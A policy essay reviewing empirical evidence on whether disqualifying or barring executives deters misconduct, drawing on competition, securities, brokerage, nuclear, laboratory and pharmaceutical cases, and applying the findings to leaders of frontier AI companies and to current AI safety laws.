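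Another difference is who gets hurt. A cartel overcharges its own customers, who have good reason to be angry when they find out. An AI company's customers may be pleased to get a better model three weeks early, and the danger may fall on people who never use it. Unless something goes wrong, the company may therefore suffer less of the reputational damage that the OFT's interviewees feared most, so deterrence would have to depend more on formal sanctions.

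## What studies of actual behaviour find

Observing what managers do when the threat changes would give better evidence than surveys. In an ideal study, a government would randomly choose half of a large group of similar companies and tell their leaders that a violation could now get them barred from office. Fines, inspections and the chance of getting caught would stay the same for everyone. Researchers would count violations in both groups, using random audits to find violations the authorities missed. If the leaders who faced a bar broke the rules less often, the difference would show how much the threat deterred them.

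No government is known to have tried this. Researchers usually rely instead on natural experiments, comparing how companies change when a new law affects some of them and not others. This method can isolate the effect of bars only if nothing else changes at the same time. In the UK, the Enterprise Act 2002 let courts disqualify directors over breaches of competition law, but it also introduced prison sentences for cartels. If cartels became rarer afterwards, fear of prison could explain the decline as well as fear of disqualification could.

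Undetected violations also make the number of cases hard to interpret, but researchers can study how that number changes over time. The CMA's 2017 literature review, *The deterrent effect of competition authorities’ work*, describes how the economist Nathan Miller did this for an American programme that offered leniency to cartel members who confessed. Prosecutions rose after the programme began in 1993, then fell below their earlier level, as expected if the authorities first caught more cartels and then deterred new ones. The same pattern after a new power to bar leaders would be good evidence of deterrence, but most authorities bar too few people for it to show up clearly.

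No published study seems to isolate how barring some people affects those who have not been barred. Existing studies cover narrower questions, such as what happens to people after misconduct and who leaves when personal risk goes up.

### Countries that bar many people

Australia relies heavily on disqualifying directors. Hedges, Bird and colleagues, in *The Policy and Practice of Enforcement of Directors' Duties by Statutory Agencies*, counted 387 sanctions for breaches of directors' duties between 2005 and 2014. At least 305 (79%) were incapacitative, meaning they restricted the person's ability to offend again. They comprised 262 disqualifications and 43 prison sentences with a minimum period in custody. The count leaves out the automatic five-year disqualifications that many convictions also bring.

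Australian policy is supposed to follow a "pyramid of enforcement", in which authorities use mild sanctions often and severe ones rarely. Hedges and colleagues found nothing like this pattern. This may be partly because disqualification is convenient. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) can disqualify someone for up to five years without going to court if they have been involved in two failed companies, and it used this power for at least 191 of the disqualifications. As in the UK, a large number of disqualifications is therefore little evidence of how the authorities treat the heads of successful companies.

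The Australian figures measure enforcement, not deterrence. Deterrence is hard to measure because 26 of the 27 people who paid civil penalties for breaches of directors' duties alone were also disqualified, so a researcher could not tell which sanction had influenced anyone else. Nobody has shown that directors became more careful. If they did, disqualification is the likelier cause because the penalties were small, with a median of A$25,000 for a single breach, an eighth of the maximum.

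There are reasons to doubt that disqualification deters other directors. Australian courts found an average of only 14 people a year liable, in a country with about 2.4 million companies. In *Enforcement of directors' duties in Australia* (2017), an article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors, Jasper Hedges said that enforcement might not be sufficient to deter misconduct. ASIC, the corporate regulator, issued press releases about only around half of the disqualifications it imposed itself. The rest may have protected the public from the people disqualified, but other directors had little chance of hearing about them.

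In April 2021, China's securities regulator banned Jia Yueting, the founder of the technology company Leshi, and several other former executives from the securities market for life over a fraud that ran from 2007 to 2016, according to Caixin's *Jia Yueting, Other Leshi Former Executives Banned from Securities Market for Life* (2021). The bans came more than four years after the fraud ended and about 14 years after it began.

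Xi (2018), in *CSRC Enforcement of Securities Laws*, examined all 447 sanction decisions the Chinese regulator made from 2006 to 2012. The regulator often punished both the company and the individuals responsible, which again makes it hard to separate the effect of a ban from that of a corporate penalty. *Punish one, teach a hundred* reports that punishing some listed companies and their executives in China did not make others behave better. That is discouraging, but the study covers regulatory punishments in general, and bans might work better than the average punishment.

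Chinese stock exchanges also criticise companies in public. In *Reputational Sanctions in China's Securities Market*, Liebman and Milhaupt used share prices and interviews to show that this criticism significantly affected companies and their executives, although it removed nobody from office. Some of the harm a bar does to a leader may therefore come from the publicity.

India has disqualified directors on a much larger scale. On 15 September 2017 the government published a list of 74,920 directors whose companies had failed to file annual returns for three consecutive years, according to IndiaCorpLaw's *Delhi High Court Rules on Disqualification of Directors*. That is about 65 times as many people as the UK's Insolvency Service disqualified in 2025/26. The article says such disqualifications discourage lax monitoring, but gives no data.

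The list would make a good natural experiment because it was sudden, followed a simple rule, and made the threat obvious to directors whose companies had missed only one or two returns. A researcher could check whether those companies filed on time more often afterwards, but no such study seems to exist. Even a strong effect might not carry over to AI safety, because a government can see at once that a return is missing, while a company can hide a skipped safety test.

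### The UK review of competition enforcement

The CMA's review covers decades of research by competition economists on deterrence. It reports an estimate that enforcement deters at least half of the harm that cartels could otherwise do. But that estimate measures the effect of having a competition authority at all. The review found much weaker evidence on the effect of a particular sanction or a somewhat larger fine.

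The CMA knew of no evidence that disqualification had a deterrent effect in competition cases. According to the review, UK authorities had been reluctant to use the power, partly because the law treats it as a way to protect the public, not to punish or deter. The CMA had begun using it actively only nine months earlier, so there was almost nothing to study. Even the 29 disqualifications it had obtained by late 2025 would be too few for most statistical work.

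The review has more on other personal sanctions, though little of it measures behaviour. In a Dutch survey, Van der Noll and colleagues asked businesspeople and advisers to choose between detailed hypothetical situations. A personal fine raised the probability that they would comply by 13 percentage points, about twice as much as a large fine on the company. This is the review's most direct comparison of personal and corporate sanctions, but it concerns fines rather than bans from office, and the respondents had nothing at stake.

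Other researchers have tried to estimate the monetary value of personal sanctions. Lande and Davis valued a year in prison at $2 million, drawing on sources such as compensation for wrongful imprisonment. Connor and Lande concluded that losing one's corporate position is often equivalent to "a very large financial penalty". But Parker and Nielsen found no evidence in an Australian survey that businesspeople saw prison as substantially more serious than the penalties they already faced. All these studies estimate how severe a sanction is, which is only one part of deterrence.

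Research on share prices suggests that corporate penalties can be weak too. Bosch and Eckard studied 127 American price-fixing indictments from 1962 to 1980. The companies' shares lost about 1% of their value around the announcement, and legal costs, fines and damages could explain only 13% of that loss. The rest may reflect profits that investors expected the companies to lose when the cartels ended. Thompson and Kaserman followed most of the same companies for longer and found that 85% had regained their earlier share price within about a year. They concluded that the indictments did not deter collusion for long. But share prices recover for many reasons, and fines were much smaller then than those regulators can impose today.

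### What executives lose without a bar

A bar adds little to deterrence if executives would lose their careers anyway. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, traced all 2,206 people whom American authorities identified as responsible in 788 cases of false financial reporting between 1978 and 2006. By the end of enforcement, 93% had lost their jobs, and most of those were explicitly fired. They also lost money through SEC fines, falls in the value of their shares and restrictions on future employment, including bars. Prosecutors charged 28% of the 2,206 with crimes, and prison sentences averaged 4.3 years.

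Many of these executives lost their jobs even though the SEC never barred them. But the 93% figure does not show that employers would have acted as firmly without the regulator. A board that expects the SEC to bar its chief executive has a good reason to fire them first. Enforcement can also take years, and some of the 2,206 would have left during that time for ordinary reasons.

Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018) found milder consequences for executives in *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* They looked at misconduct between 2003 and 2015 and included serious cases that the SEC had not pursued. Only 39% of the executives were fired when the misconduct came out, and 64% of those fired found new jobs. The two studies cover different kinds of cases and measure job loss at different times, so the difference in their results does not prove that punishment became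 milder after 2003.

The new jobs were usually at small private companies, which an SEC officer and director bar usually does not cover. So for many of these people, a bar would have ruled out few of the jobs they took.

Amiram and colleagues also estimated each executive's financial gains and losses. Gains included bonuses and profits on shares, and losses included fines, lost earnings and the fall in the value of the executive's shares. On average, an executive gained $10 million from the misconduct and lost $26.7 million from its discovery, but 26% of the executives gained more than they lost.

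| Source of the case | Average gain | Average loss | Executives who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC enforcement | $5.3 million | $20 million | 2.7% |
| Investor lawsuits | $13.4 million | $38.5 million | 24.1% |
| Corrected accounts | $6.9 million | $13.5 million | 32.1% |

The SEC figure is one person out of 37. The SEC may choose cases in which executives have more to lose, so its involvement does not necessarily explain the difference. The estimates also leave out disgrace and any executives in the SEC cases who were under criminal investigation, which makes misconduct look more profitable than it was.

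Only 7% of those who came out ahead had been fired, so a bar that reliably removed people from their jobs might have turned some of these gains into losses. But an executive with a large shareholding can lose more on the shares than from losing the job. Arthur Knapp, the finance chief of the technology company OCZ, lost about $7.1 million on shares, about $404,000 in future earnings, and $130,000 in fines and repayments. The founder of an AI company may likewise have far more money in its shares than in future pay, although a bar would also take away the founder's control.

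These results depend heavily on the chance of detection. If executives had known their own gains and losses in advance and faced a 25% chance of getting caught, more than half would have expected to profit. At 5% the share rises to 78%, and at 95% it falls to 28%. The calculation assumes that people care only about money, but it supports the theoretical argument for spending more on detection.

The labour market may punish AI safety failures less than false accounts. Investors lose money when a company's accounts turn out to be false, so they want the people responsible removed. Karpoff and colleagues found that executives were more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct cost shareholders more and when the company was better governed. But skipping a safety test may make shareholders richer, at least for a while, and a board that answers to a founder may be unable to fire that founder.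 *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* similarly finds that concentrated ownership limits the Chinese stock market's ability to deter fraud by controlling shareholders.

In lecture slides about misconduct research, Jonathan Karpoff says that reputation is the main deterrent to financial misconduct and consumer fraud, while legal penalties are the main deterrent to bribery and environmental violations. A company that endangers outsiders with an unsafe model resembles a polluter more than it resembles a company that cheats its investors. If the comparison holds, deterrence depends more on legal sanctions of every kind in AI than in financial reporting. That would strengthen the case for bars and the case for larger fines equally.

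### Brokers who offend again, and brokers who leave

Brokerage has much better data than most industries because FINRA publishes brokers' employment and disciplinary records. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used these records to follow about 1.2 million American advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, such as a regulatory offence or a customer dispute that ended in the customer's favour. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues at the same firm, in the same place at the same time.

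Firms often act against offenders. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of them found another job in the industry within a year. Their new employers tended to pay less and employ more people with misconduct records. Egan and colleagues also looked at firms that had closed, where everyone needed a new job whatever their record, and found the same pattern. Some firms seem to specialise in customers who do not know they can look up an adviser's record.

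This suggests that dismissal and ordinary discipline often fail to deter people who have already offended. It does not test FINRA's bars, because a barred broker leaves the industry and cannot appear in the data as a repeat offender. It also does not show how many of the other 93% would have cheated if FINRA could not bar them.

The results support incapacitation, because past misconduct predicts future misconduct. But FINRA bars only a small share of advisers with misconduct records. About 45,000 advisers had such records, or 7 percent of the roughly 650,000 registered at the time, and FINRA barred 517 people in 2016. Many of the 45,000 had done nothing that would justify a bar, but a broker with one offence could reasonably expect to keep working.

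Barring a broker protects customers less if the broker can do similar work under another regulator. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025), in *Regulatory leakage among financial advisors*, describe the case of Terrence Reid Pipenhagen, whom FINRA barred in 2008 after accusing him of sending clients false account statements. In 2010 the federal commodities regulator fined him $150,000 and effectively shut him out of the industry it regulates too. He kept the insurance licence he already had, and in 2022 he could still sell life insurance and variable annuities, retirement products whose value depends on investments.

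The study mainly concerns rules that FINRA proposed in 2018 and 2019 to push high-risk brokers out of the industry without barring them. A firm would need FINRA's approval before hiring brokers with a substantial record of misconduct, and firms that employed many such people could be labelled "restricted" and required to set money aside for customers' claims. Honigsberg and colleagues compared brokers targeted by the rules with similar brokers at the same firm, in the same county and year. This comes closer to the ideal study than most research on personal sanctions, because it compares people who faced a new threat with people who did not.

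Targeted brokers who also held insurance licences became about two percentage points more likely to leave FINRA's system each year than before, while those without an insurance licence became no more likely to leave. The licensed brokers started leaving after the rules were proposed, two years before they took effect, which shows that a credible threat can change behaviour quickly. Leaving was not always the broker's choice, because some firms had begun dismissing high-risk brokers to avoid the cost of the new rules.

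Nearly all of those who left stayed in finance, with 98% holding insurance licences at the end of the study. More than 90% of these could sell annuities. Almost 15% had also returned to brokerage at another firm. Those who moved to insurance probably faced weaker supervision, because state insurance regulators generally set lower standards and publish less about misconduct. Former brokers with misconduct records continued to commit misconduct at higher rates in insurance.

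The study measures which brokers left, not whether those who stayed became more honest, so it does not establish FINRA's general deterrent effect. It does suggest that the threat of exclusion is weaker for people who can work elsewhere. A FINRA bar may end a broker's whole career, but a broker who also holds an insurance licence loses only part of it. The head of an AI company might similarly be able to move to a company or country that the bar does not cover.

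### Making individuals answerable

A reform in India offers some evidence on whether personal risk deters able people from serving on boards. It made independent directors (board members outside the company's management) personally liable for fraud, with no limit on the liability, and added civil and criminal penalties. Courts froze some directors' personal assets and rejected the defence that they had no part in running the company day to day.

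In *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving on Corporate Boards?*, Naaraayanan and Nielsen found that independent directors left their boards in greater numbers after the reform. People were most reluctant to serve where the risk of lawsuits was high, the company was hard to monitor, or the pay was poor. Experts became more likely to leave, as did directors who often missed meetings. Those who stayed attended more often.

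Share prices fell when the law passed, and the reactions to directors' replacements implied that the law had made companies worth 1.16% less. Investors therefore seem to have thought the loss of expertise outweighed the better attendance. The estimate covers only effects on shareholders, so it could miss a gain to the public. The study also does not show whether fraud became less common.

The Indian result points to a risk of over-deterrence, but that risk may be smaller for AI chief executives. An independent director usually has other work and can give up a board seat fairly easily, whereas a founder who has spent years building an AI company has much more to lose by resigning. The threat also differs, because unlimited liability can take a person's savings while a bar takes only their position. The outside directors of an AI company are a closer parallel, and some might well resign if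 a safety failure could get them barred from every board.

Companies can change their directors' insurance when personal risk rises, which complicates such studies. Chakrabarti and Subramanian (2012), in *Deterrence for Independent Directors and Corporate Boards*, tried to avoid this problem by studying an unexpected corporate scandal in India, which gave companies no time to prepare.

Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators must approve the most senior people in banks. If a bank breaks a rule, the regulators can act against the manager in charge of the area where the breach happened for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Regulators could already ban people from working in finance, so in the deterrence model, the regime raised the probability of a personal sanction more than its severity.

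The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, evaluated the regime in 2020. It drew largely on the views of firms and senior managers, most of whom thought the regime had improved behaviour. Their views are useful evidence that managers noticed the change, but they were assessing themselves for their own regulator, and these views do not show that banks took fewer risks.

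Researchers have not yet established whether the regime reduced risk-taking. A statistical study could compare firms already under the regime with those still waiting, because it applied to banks in 2016, to insurers in late 2018 and to most other financial firms a year later. The study would have to allow for other changes in the same years, including Brexit and new rules that separated large banks' retail business from their investment banking.

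### How the studies compare

Honigsberg and colleagues have the strongest design for showing that a personal threat changes behaviour, but the change they measured was people leaving the industry. After the Indian reform, people also responded to personal risk mostly by leaving. No study in the table compares misconduct by leaders who faced a bar with misconduct by similar leaders who faced only a corporate fine.

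| Study | What the researchers did | Main finding | Main weakness as evidence on bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The deterrent effect of competition authorities’ work* | Reviewed research on cartels and mergers | Enforcement as a whole deters | Found no evidence on disqualification |
| Karpoff and colleagues | Traced 2,206 people named in US cases | 93% lost their jobs | Covers only people the authorities pursued |
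| Amiram and colleagues | Estimated executives' gains and losses | 26% came out ahead | Leaves out disgrace and undetected cases |
| Egan and colleagues | Followed 1.2 million advisers | Past offenders were five times as likely to offend | Barred brokers drop out of the data |
| Honigsberg and colleagues | Compared targeted brokers with colleagues | Targeted brokers left, mostly for insurance | Tests hiring rules and measures departures |
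| Hedges and colleagues | Counted 387 Australian sanctions | 79% were incapacitative | Does not measure directors' behaviour |
| Naaraayanan and Nielsen | Studied boards around an Indian reform | More directors left and attendance improved | Tests liability, and only for independent directors |
| Prudential Regulation Authority | Gathered the views of UK financial firms | Most reported better behaviour | Relies on firms' own accounts |

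## Bars imposed for safety failures in hazardous industries

Most of the bars described so far followed fraud, price-fixing or insolvency. A frontier AI company could release a dangerous model without any of these. Some hazardous industries offer a closer comparison, because authorities there have removed people over safety failures.

Cases from these industries can show that an authority is able to identify the people responsible for a safety failure, prove enough against them to impose a bar, and defend the decision on appeal. But they can't show that bars reduce accidents, because nobody knows how the same companies would have behaved without the threat of a bar, and serious accidents and safety bars are both too rare for a reliable statistical comparison.

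### British workplaces

When a British company commits a safety offence, a court can also convict a director personally. Under section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, the prosecutor must show that the offence happened with the director's consent or connivance, or through the director's neglect. Verrico and Steele explain in *Most recent HSE statistics show limited action against management* that neglect includes failing to act on information the director should have known about. After a conviction, the court can disqualify the director under section 2 of the Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986, without proof of dishonesty and even if the company is solvent.

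Courts hardly used this power for almost 20 years. Alan Neal and Frank Wright, law professors at the University of Warwick, studied it in 2005 for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety. In the records available to them, they found only ten directors whom courts had disqualified for safety reasons since the Act took effect in 1986. The University of Warwick's press release on the study, *Courts disqualify company directors risking pounds almost 300 times more often*, compares this with more than 1,500 disqualifications a year for insolvency and other financial reasons.

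The "almost 300" in the headline looks like a mistake. At 1,500 a year, courts would have disqualified more than 25,000 directors for financial reasons over the period, or more than 2,500 for each safety case. Neither ratio proves that courts were lenient about safety, because company failures are far more common than safety convictions. A more useful measure is the number of convicted directors whom the courts went on to disqualify. Between April 2002 and March 2004 there were none, according to research by a trade union and a campaign group described in Personnel Today's *Directors not called to account for health and safety breaches*.

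Neal and Wright thought the problem was ignorance of the law, which they considered clear enough. They interviewed senior managers at HSE and in local authorities, which also enforce safety law, and found "a marked absence of awareness" of the available powers. They recommended guidelines on when prosecutors should ask for disqualification. They also wanted prosecutors to remind the court of its power to disqualify after every relevant guilty verdict, which suggests that judges could not be relied on to consider disqualification unprompted.

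In May 2006 inspectors were told to seek disqualification more often, according to HSE's *A survey of the use and effectiveness of the Company Directors Disqualification*. The table shows later figures from HSE's replies to freedom-of-information requests. SHP's *More senior managers prosecuted for health and safety failings* gives the figures up to 2010/11. HSE had not fully checked these, and the disqualifications may include a few people convicted under other sections. Verrico and Steele give the figures for 2018/19.

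| Year | Prosecuted under section 37 | Convicted under section 37 | Disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | 10 | 5 | – |
| 2008/09 | 36 | – | 3 |
| 2009/10 | 36 | – | 0 |
| 2010/11 | 43 | 35 | 3 |
| 2018/19 | 29 | 23 | 4 |

Courts disqualified six people in the three years to March 2011, compared with about one every two years in the Warwick study. Prosecutions also rose steeply, so the new instructions on disqualification may explain little of the increase. In 2018/19, courts still disqualified fewer than one in five of the people they convicted. They gave nine people custodial sentences, ranging from a suspended sentence to ten months in prison. Courts imposed custodial sentences more often than disqualification, the milder sanction, which is odd and may mean that prosecutors were still forgetting to ask for disqualification.

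The heads of large companies have little to fear from any of this. The lawyers Verrico and Steele could not trace any director or manager of a large company among those convicted in 2018/19. However, they report that the prospect of personal prosecution often causes "sleepless nights", even though the risk is low.

Prosecutors can bring charges before an accident happens. Of the 43 people prosecuted in 2010/11, 21 were charged after investigations in which no incident had occurred. In a recent case, HSE inspectors found that Truro Sawmills, a timber company in Cornwall, was not protecting workers from wood dust, which can cause cancer, and had not trained them properly to use lift trucks. The inspectors served improvement notices, which legally require a company to fix a problem, but the company did not comply. In August 2026 a court fined the company £20,000 and its managing director, Alistair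 Wright, £5,000. It also disqualified Wright for five years at HSE's request, according to HSE's *Cornwall sawmill and company director fined after failing to act*. David Barker, the director of a Kent waste company, was also disqualified for five years after the company failed to comply with two HSE notices.

These companies are very small, but the notices would also be useful against a large one. It is much easier to prove what a chief executive knew once an inspector has described the problem in writing and set a deadline for fixing it. An AI regulator with the power to issue such notices could make a leader's responsibility clear before anything went wrong.

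### Nuclear power: the Davis-Besse orders

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses companies to run nuclear plants. Until 1991 it could usually act against a plant's employees only through the company, for example by fining it or making it remove someone from licensed work. The NRC wanted a new rule because, it said, these measures "only indirectly reach an individual".

The resulting deliberate misconduct rule applies to individuals. Its current text in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations) forbids deliberate misconduct that puts a licensed company in violation of the NRC's requirements, or would have if nobody had detected it. It also forbids knowingly giving the NRC information that is incomplete or inaccurate in some important respect. The NRC can punish either violation with an order barring the person from all the work it licenses, at every plant.

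People can normally contest such an order before it takes effect. But the NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) explains that an order can apply at once if the violation was wilful or public safety requires it. The person can ask the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of judges within the NRC, to lift the immediate effect, and the Board generally decides within 15 days. At that stage the NRC's staff need "adequate evidence", less than they would need to show that the misconduct probably happened. The NRC accepted that people might lose their jobs while their cases were pending, but it put safety first. Unlike FINRA, the NRC is a government agency, and federal law expressly allows it to act before a hearing.

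The NRC used this power after serious damage was found in March 2002 to the reactor vessel head (the reactor's lid) at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. It concluded that employees had given it incomplete and inaccurate information about the lid's condition. According to EHS Today's *Former FirstEnergy Employees Banished from Nuclear Industry*, an NRC official said the agency would have shut the plant immediately if it had known the lid was leaking. The case resembles an AI company misreporting its safety tests, because the regulator relied on what the company told it.

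The NRC fined the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, $5.45 million. It also barred a senior design engineer for one year and ordered five-year bars for four other people.

| Person | Post | Date of five-year order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Siemaszko | System engineer | April 2005 | Settled in 2009, with a ban until April 2010 |
| David Geisen | Manager of design engineering | January 2006 | Won before the Board in 2009 and on appeal in 2010 |
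| Dale Miller | Compliance supervisor | January 2006 | Settled in September 2006 and could return to work |
| Steven Moffitt | Technical services director | January 2006 | Settled in December 2006 |

Miller's ban lasted less than nine months. After exchanging evidence with his lawyers, the NRC's staff no longer doubted his trustworthiness. He agreed to write a letter about what he had learned and to give talks at two industry events, one of them for young nuclear workers. The Board expected the talks to have "a remarkable educational effect", according to the NRC's *Order (Approving Proposed Settlement and Dismissing Proceeding)* (2006). If so, the threat of a bar may have done more for safety as a bargaining tool than the bar itself would have. But the NRC had kept a man it later trusted out of his industry for most of a year. Moffitt's obligations lasted longer. More than three years later,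 he was still explaining to the NRC how he had carried them out, in *Response Regarding Actions Taken to Meet Terms of Settlement Agreement* (Moffitt, 2010).

Siemaszko's case was on hold during his criminal prosecution. In 2008 a jury found him guilty of lying to the NRC, and he received three years' probation and a $4,500 fine. He then accepted a ban that ended in April 2010, when the original five-year ban would have expired. By then he would have been out of the industry for almost eight years, according to the NRC's *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case* (2009). An NRC official said this would send a strong message to the industry, but offered no evidence that it had changed anyone's behaviour.

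A jury convicted Geisen too, but he got his bar overturned. The judge had told the jurors they could convict him if he knew his statements to the NRC were false or if he had shown deliberate ignorance, which roughly means suspecting the truth and choosing not to find out. The jury did not say which it had found. Since the NRC's rule covers only actual knowledge, the Board could not treat the verdict as proof and had to judge the evidence for itself. A majority of the Board set the order aside in August 2009, and the NRC's commissioners upheld that decision a year later, according to their minutes (NRC, 2010).

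Geisen won more than three and a half years after the order was issued. He had never asked the Board to lift the order's immediate effect. He then claimed more than $250,000 in legal fees from the government, but the Board denied the claim, holding that the law on such claims did not apply and that the staff's case had been "substantially justified" in any event. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Denying Application for Attorneys' Fees)* (2011) also mentions that his employer had agreed to indemnify him, so it was unclear whether he had paid the lawyers himself.

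After Geisen's case, the NRC considered adding deliberate ignorance to its rule. It dropped the idea in 2015 because the standard was too subjective to apply easily. The rule therefore still gives people some reason to avoid learning about a problem.

None of the people barred over Davis-Besse ran the company. The NRC has ordered a bar for someone more senior at least once. It ordered a five-year bar for Joseph Shea, a former vice president of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power producer owned by the federal government. The case concerned discrimination, under a rule that protects workers who raise safety concerns. The NRC's Board granted Shea's request to lift the order's immediate effect, according to Conner & Winters' *NRC Board Grants TVA Executive's Motion to Aside Immediate Effectiveness*.

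The deliberate misconduct rule had been in force for a decade when Davis-Besse's employees misinformed the NRC in 2001, so it did not deter everyone. It may have prevented false reports elsewhere, but nobody can count them.

### Theranos: one founder, two bars

Elizabeth Holmes received one bar for endangering patients and another for misleading investors. The first came from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies medical laboratories. CMS (2016) told her company, Theranos, that its laboratory in Newark, California, had failed five major requirements. One failure, in blood testing, put patients' health and safety in "immediate jeopardy". CMS proposed to revoke the laboratory's certificate and fine the company $10,000 a day until it fixed the problems.

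The ban on Holmes followed automatically from the revocation. When a laboratory loses its certificate, federal law bars its owners and operators, including its director, from owning or running any laboratory for at least two years. CMS did not have to prove that Holmes knew about any faulty test. Owners and operators could not avoid the ban by leaving or by closing the laboratory. Theranos said that the laboratory's earlier directors no longer held any position there, but CMS still held one of them responsible because he had been in charge during the inspection.

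In July 2016, less than seven months after the inspection ended, Theranos announced that CMS had imposed the sanctions (PBS, *Elizabeth Holmes, Theranos CEO, banned from operating medical laboratory for two years*). The company was already in trouble over press investigations of its technology. An appeal would have postponed the ban, because the two years run from the revocation and a laboratory keeps its certificate until the hearing is over. To protect patients in the meantime, CMS could stop the laboratory's blood-cell testing within eight days, whether or not the company appealed. An AI regulator could similarly halt a dangerous release at once and take longer to decide whether to bar the company's leader.

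The SEC acted in March 2018, about 20 months after CMS. Holmes settled its claims that she had deceived investors about the company's technology and business, and accepted a ten-year officer and director bar. The two cases were independent, since the danger to patients and the alleged deception of investors could each have occurred without the other.

The longer bar arguably threatened Holmes's business less, because it did not stop her from running Theranos, a private company. The much shorter laboratory ban threatened the company's main activity, because Theranos could not own a working laboratory while Holmes owned and ran the company. Similarly, the founder of a private AI company would lose much more from a two-year ban on training or releasing frontier models than from a ten-year ban on serving on the boards of listed companies.

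### Purdue: barred without proof of intent

The US government barred three executives of the Purdue Frederick Company from federal health programmes over a fraud, without having to prove that they knew about it. Purdue employees had marketed the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than others. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug with intent to defraud, a felony, and it paid about $600 million in total.

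Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, all senior officers of Purdue, pleaded guilty to a lesser offence of misbranding, which requires no intent. Prosecutors relied on the "responsible corporate officer" doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Park* (1975). Under this doctrine, an officer who had the responsibility and authority to prevent a violation of food and drug law, or to correct it promptly, can be guilty of it without having taken part in it or known about it. Each of the three received a $5,000 fine, three years' probation and 400 hours of community service. Together they also had to give up about $34.5 million of their pay from the company.

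Several months later, the Department of Health and Human Services excluded them from federal health programmes for 20 years. These programmes buy so many medicines that an excluded executive would struggle to find work at a drug company. The department later cut the period to 15 years because the three had helped the authorities fight abuse of OxyContin. The department's appeals board then cut it to 12 years because it found no evidence that the misbranded drug had harmed patients in the programmes.

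The executives then argued in court that the law did not allow the department to exclude them at all. The department could exclude people for a minor offence "relating to fraud", but they said theirs did not qualify because it required no dishonesty. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed in *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012). It held that their offence was sufficiently connected to fraud because it consisted of failing to prevent one.

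But the court told the department to reconsider the length of the exclusion, because the department had not explained why these cases deserved 12 years. Holland & Knight's *D.C. Circuit Invalidates Lengthy Exclusion* (2012) notes that the normal period for a minor drug offence is three years, which the department can lengthen or shorten depending on the circumstances. The department had cited earlier exclusions of more than ten years. According to Mintz (2012), the court considered these irrelevant because they were for offences with a compulsory exclusion of at least five years. In comparable cases, where exclusion was optional, none had exceeded four years. The court ruled 2–1, as BioCentury's *Appeals court upholds HHS's exclusion of former Purdue execs* reports.

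The court held only that the department had to justify such a departure from its own practice, not that 12 years was too long. A new AI regulator would have no past cases to follow. Its bars would be more likely to survive an appeal if it published guidance on their length before imposing any.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine would suit AI failures that start with junior staff, because a chief executive nearly always has the authority to prevent or correct a safety failure, even a badly sealed test environment that only a few engineers knew about. The doctrine has the drawbacks of strict liability. Purdue is an imperfect precedent for a bar based purely on safety, since the exclusion depended on fraud by the company's employees.

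### Proof, speed and seniority

The table compares these bars. Holmes accepted the SEC's bar in a settlement, so the entry on proof gives what the SEC would have needed in a contested case.

| Bar | Trigger | What the authority must prove about the person | Speed | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK safety disqualification | A safety conviction | Consent, connivance or neglect, under section 37 | After conviction | Apparently no heads of large companies |
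| NRC order over Davis-Besse | False or incomplete information | Actual knowledge | Three to four years after the damage came to light | Engineers and managers |
| CMS laboratory ban | Loss of the laboratory's certificate | That they owned, ran or directed the laboratory | Less than seven months after the inspection ended | The founder, among others |
| Purdue exclusion | Failure to prevent a fraud | Authority to prevent or correct it | Months after conviction | Senior officers |
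| SEC bar on Holmes | Misleading investors | Fraud and unfitness | About 20 months after the laboratory ban | The founder |

CMS and the Department of Health and Human Services barred top company leaders without having to prove what they knew. The NRC had to prove knowledge, and in the Davis-Besse cases it acted against the people who had handled the information. The SEC also has to prove a guilty state of mind, but founders often speak to investors themselves, which makes them easier to connect to a false statement. A rule that required proof of knowledge could therefore apply to an AI chief executive who signed a false safety report, but probably not to one who only underfunded and understaffed testing.

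The American bars that required less fault also tended to be shorter. The laboratory ban required no fault and could be as short as two years, and exclusion for a minor offence normally lasts three. The longest Davis-Besse orders, for deliberate misconduct, were for five years, and Holmes's bar for fraud was for ten. The department broke with this pattern when it excluded the Purdue executives for 12 years, and the court demanded an explanation. Legislators who want to bar AI leaders without proof that they knew about a failure might have to accept bars of two or three years.

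## What AI safety laws penalise today, and whom

The AI safety laws of California, New York and the European Union penalise the developer and do not bar anyone from running a company. The developer's shareholders therefore pay, while the chief executive who made the decision that broke the law owes the state nothing. Bills in the US Congress would raise the fines. A few proposals would also penalise individuals, but with fines or prison rather than a ban from office.

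### The laws already passed

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with the framework. A reasonable statement made in good faith is not a violation, even if it turns out to be wrong.

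A company is therefore liable if it breaks its own framework, even if nobody is hurt. But it can also change the framework, and SB 53 gives it 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. If the framework required three more weeks of testing, a chief executive could arguably drop that requirement, release the model at once and publish the justification within 30 days without breaking the law.

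SB 53 does not penalise harm as such. A company that followed a weak framework and reported the resulting disaster on time would owe no penalty under the law. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* notes that damages for such incidents would come through existing liability law.

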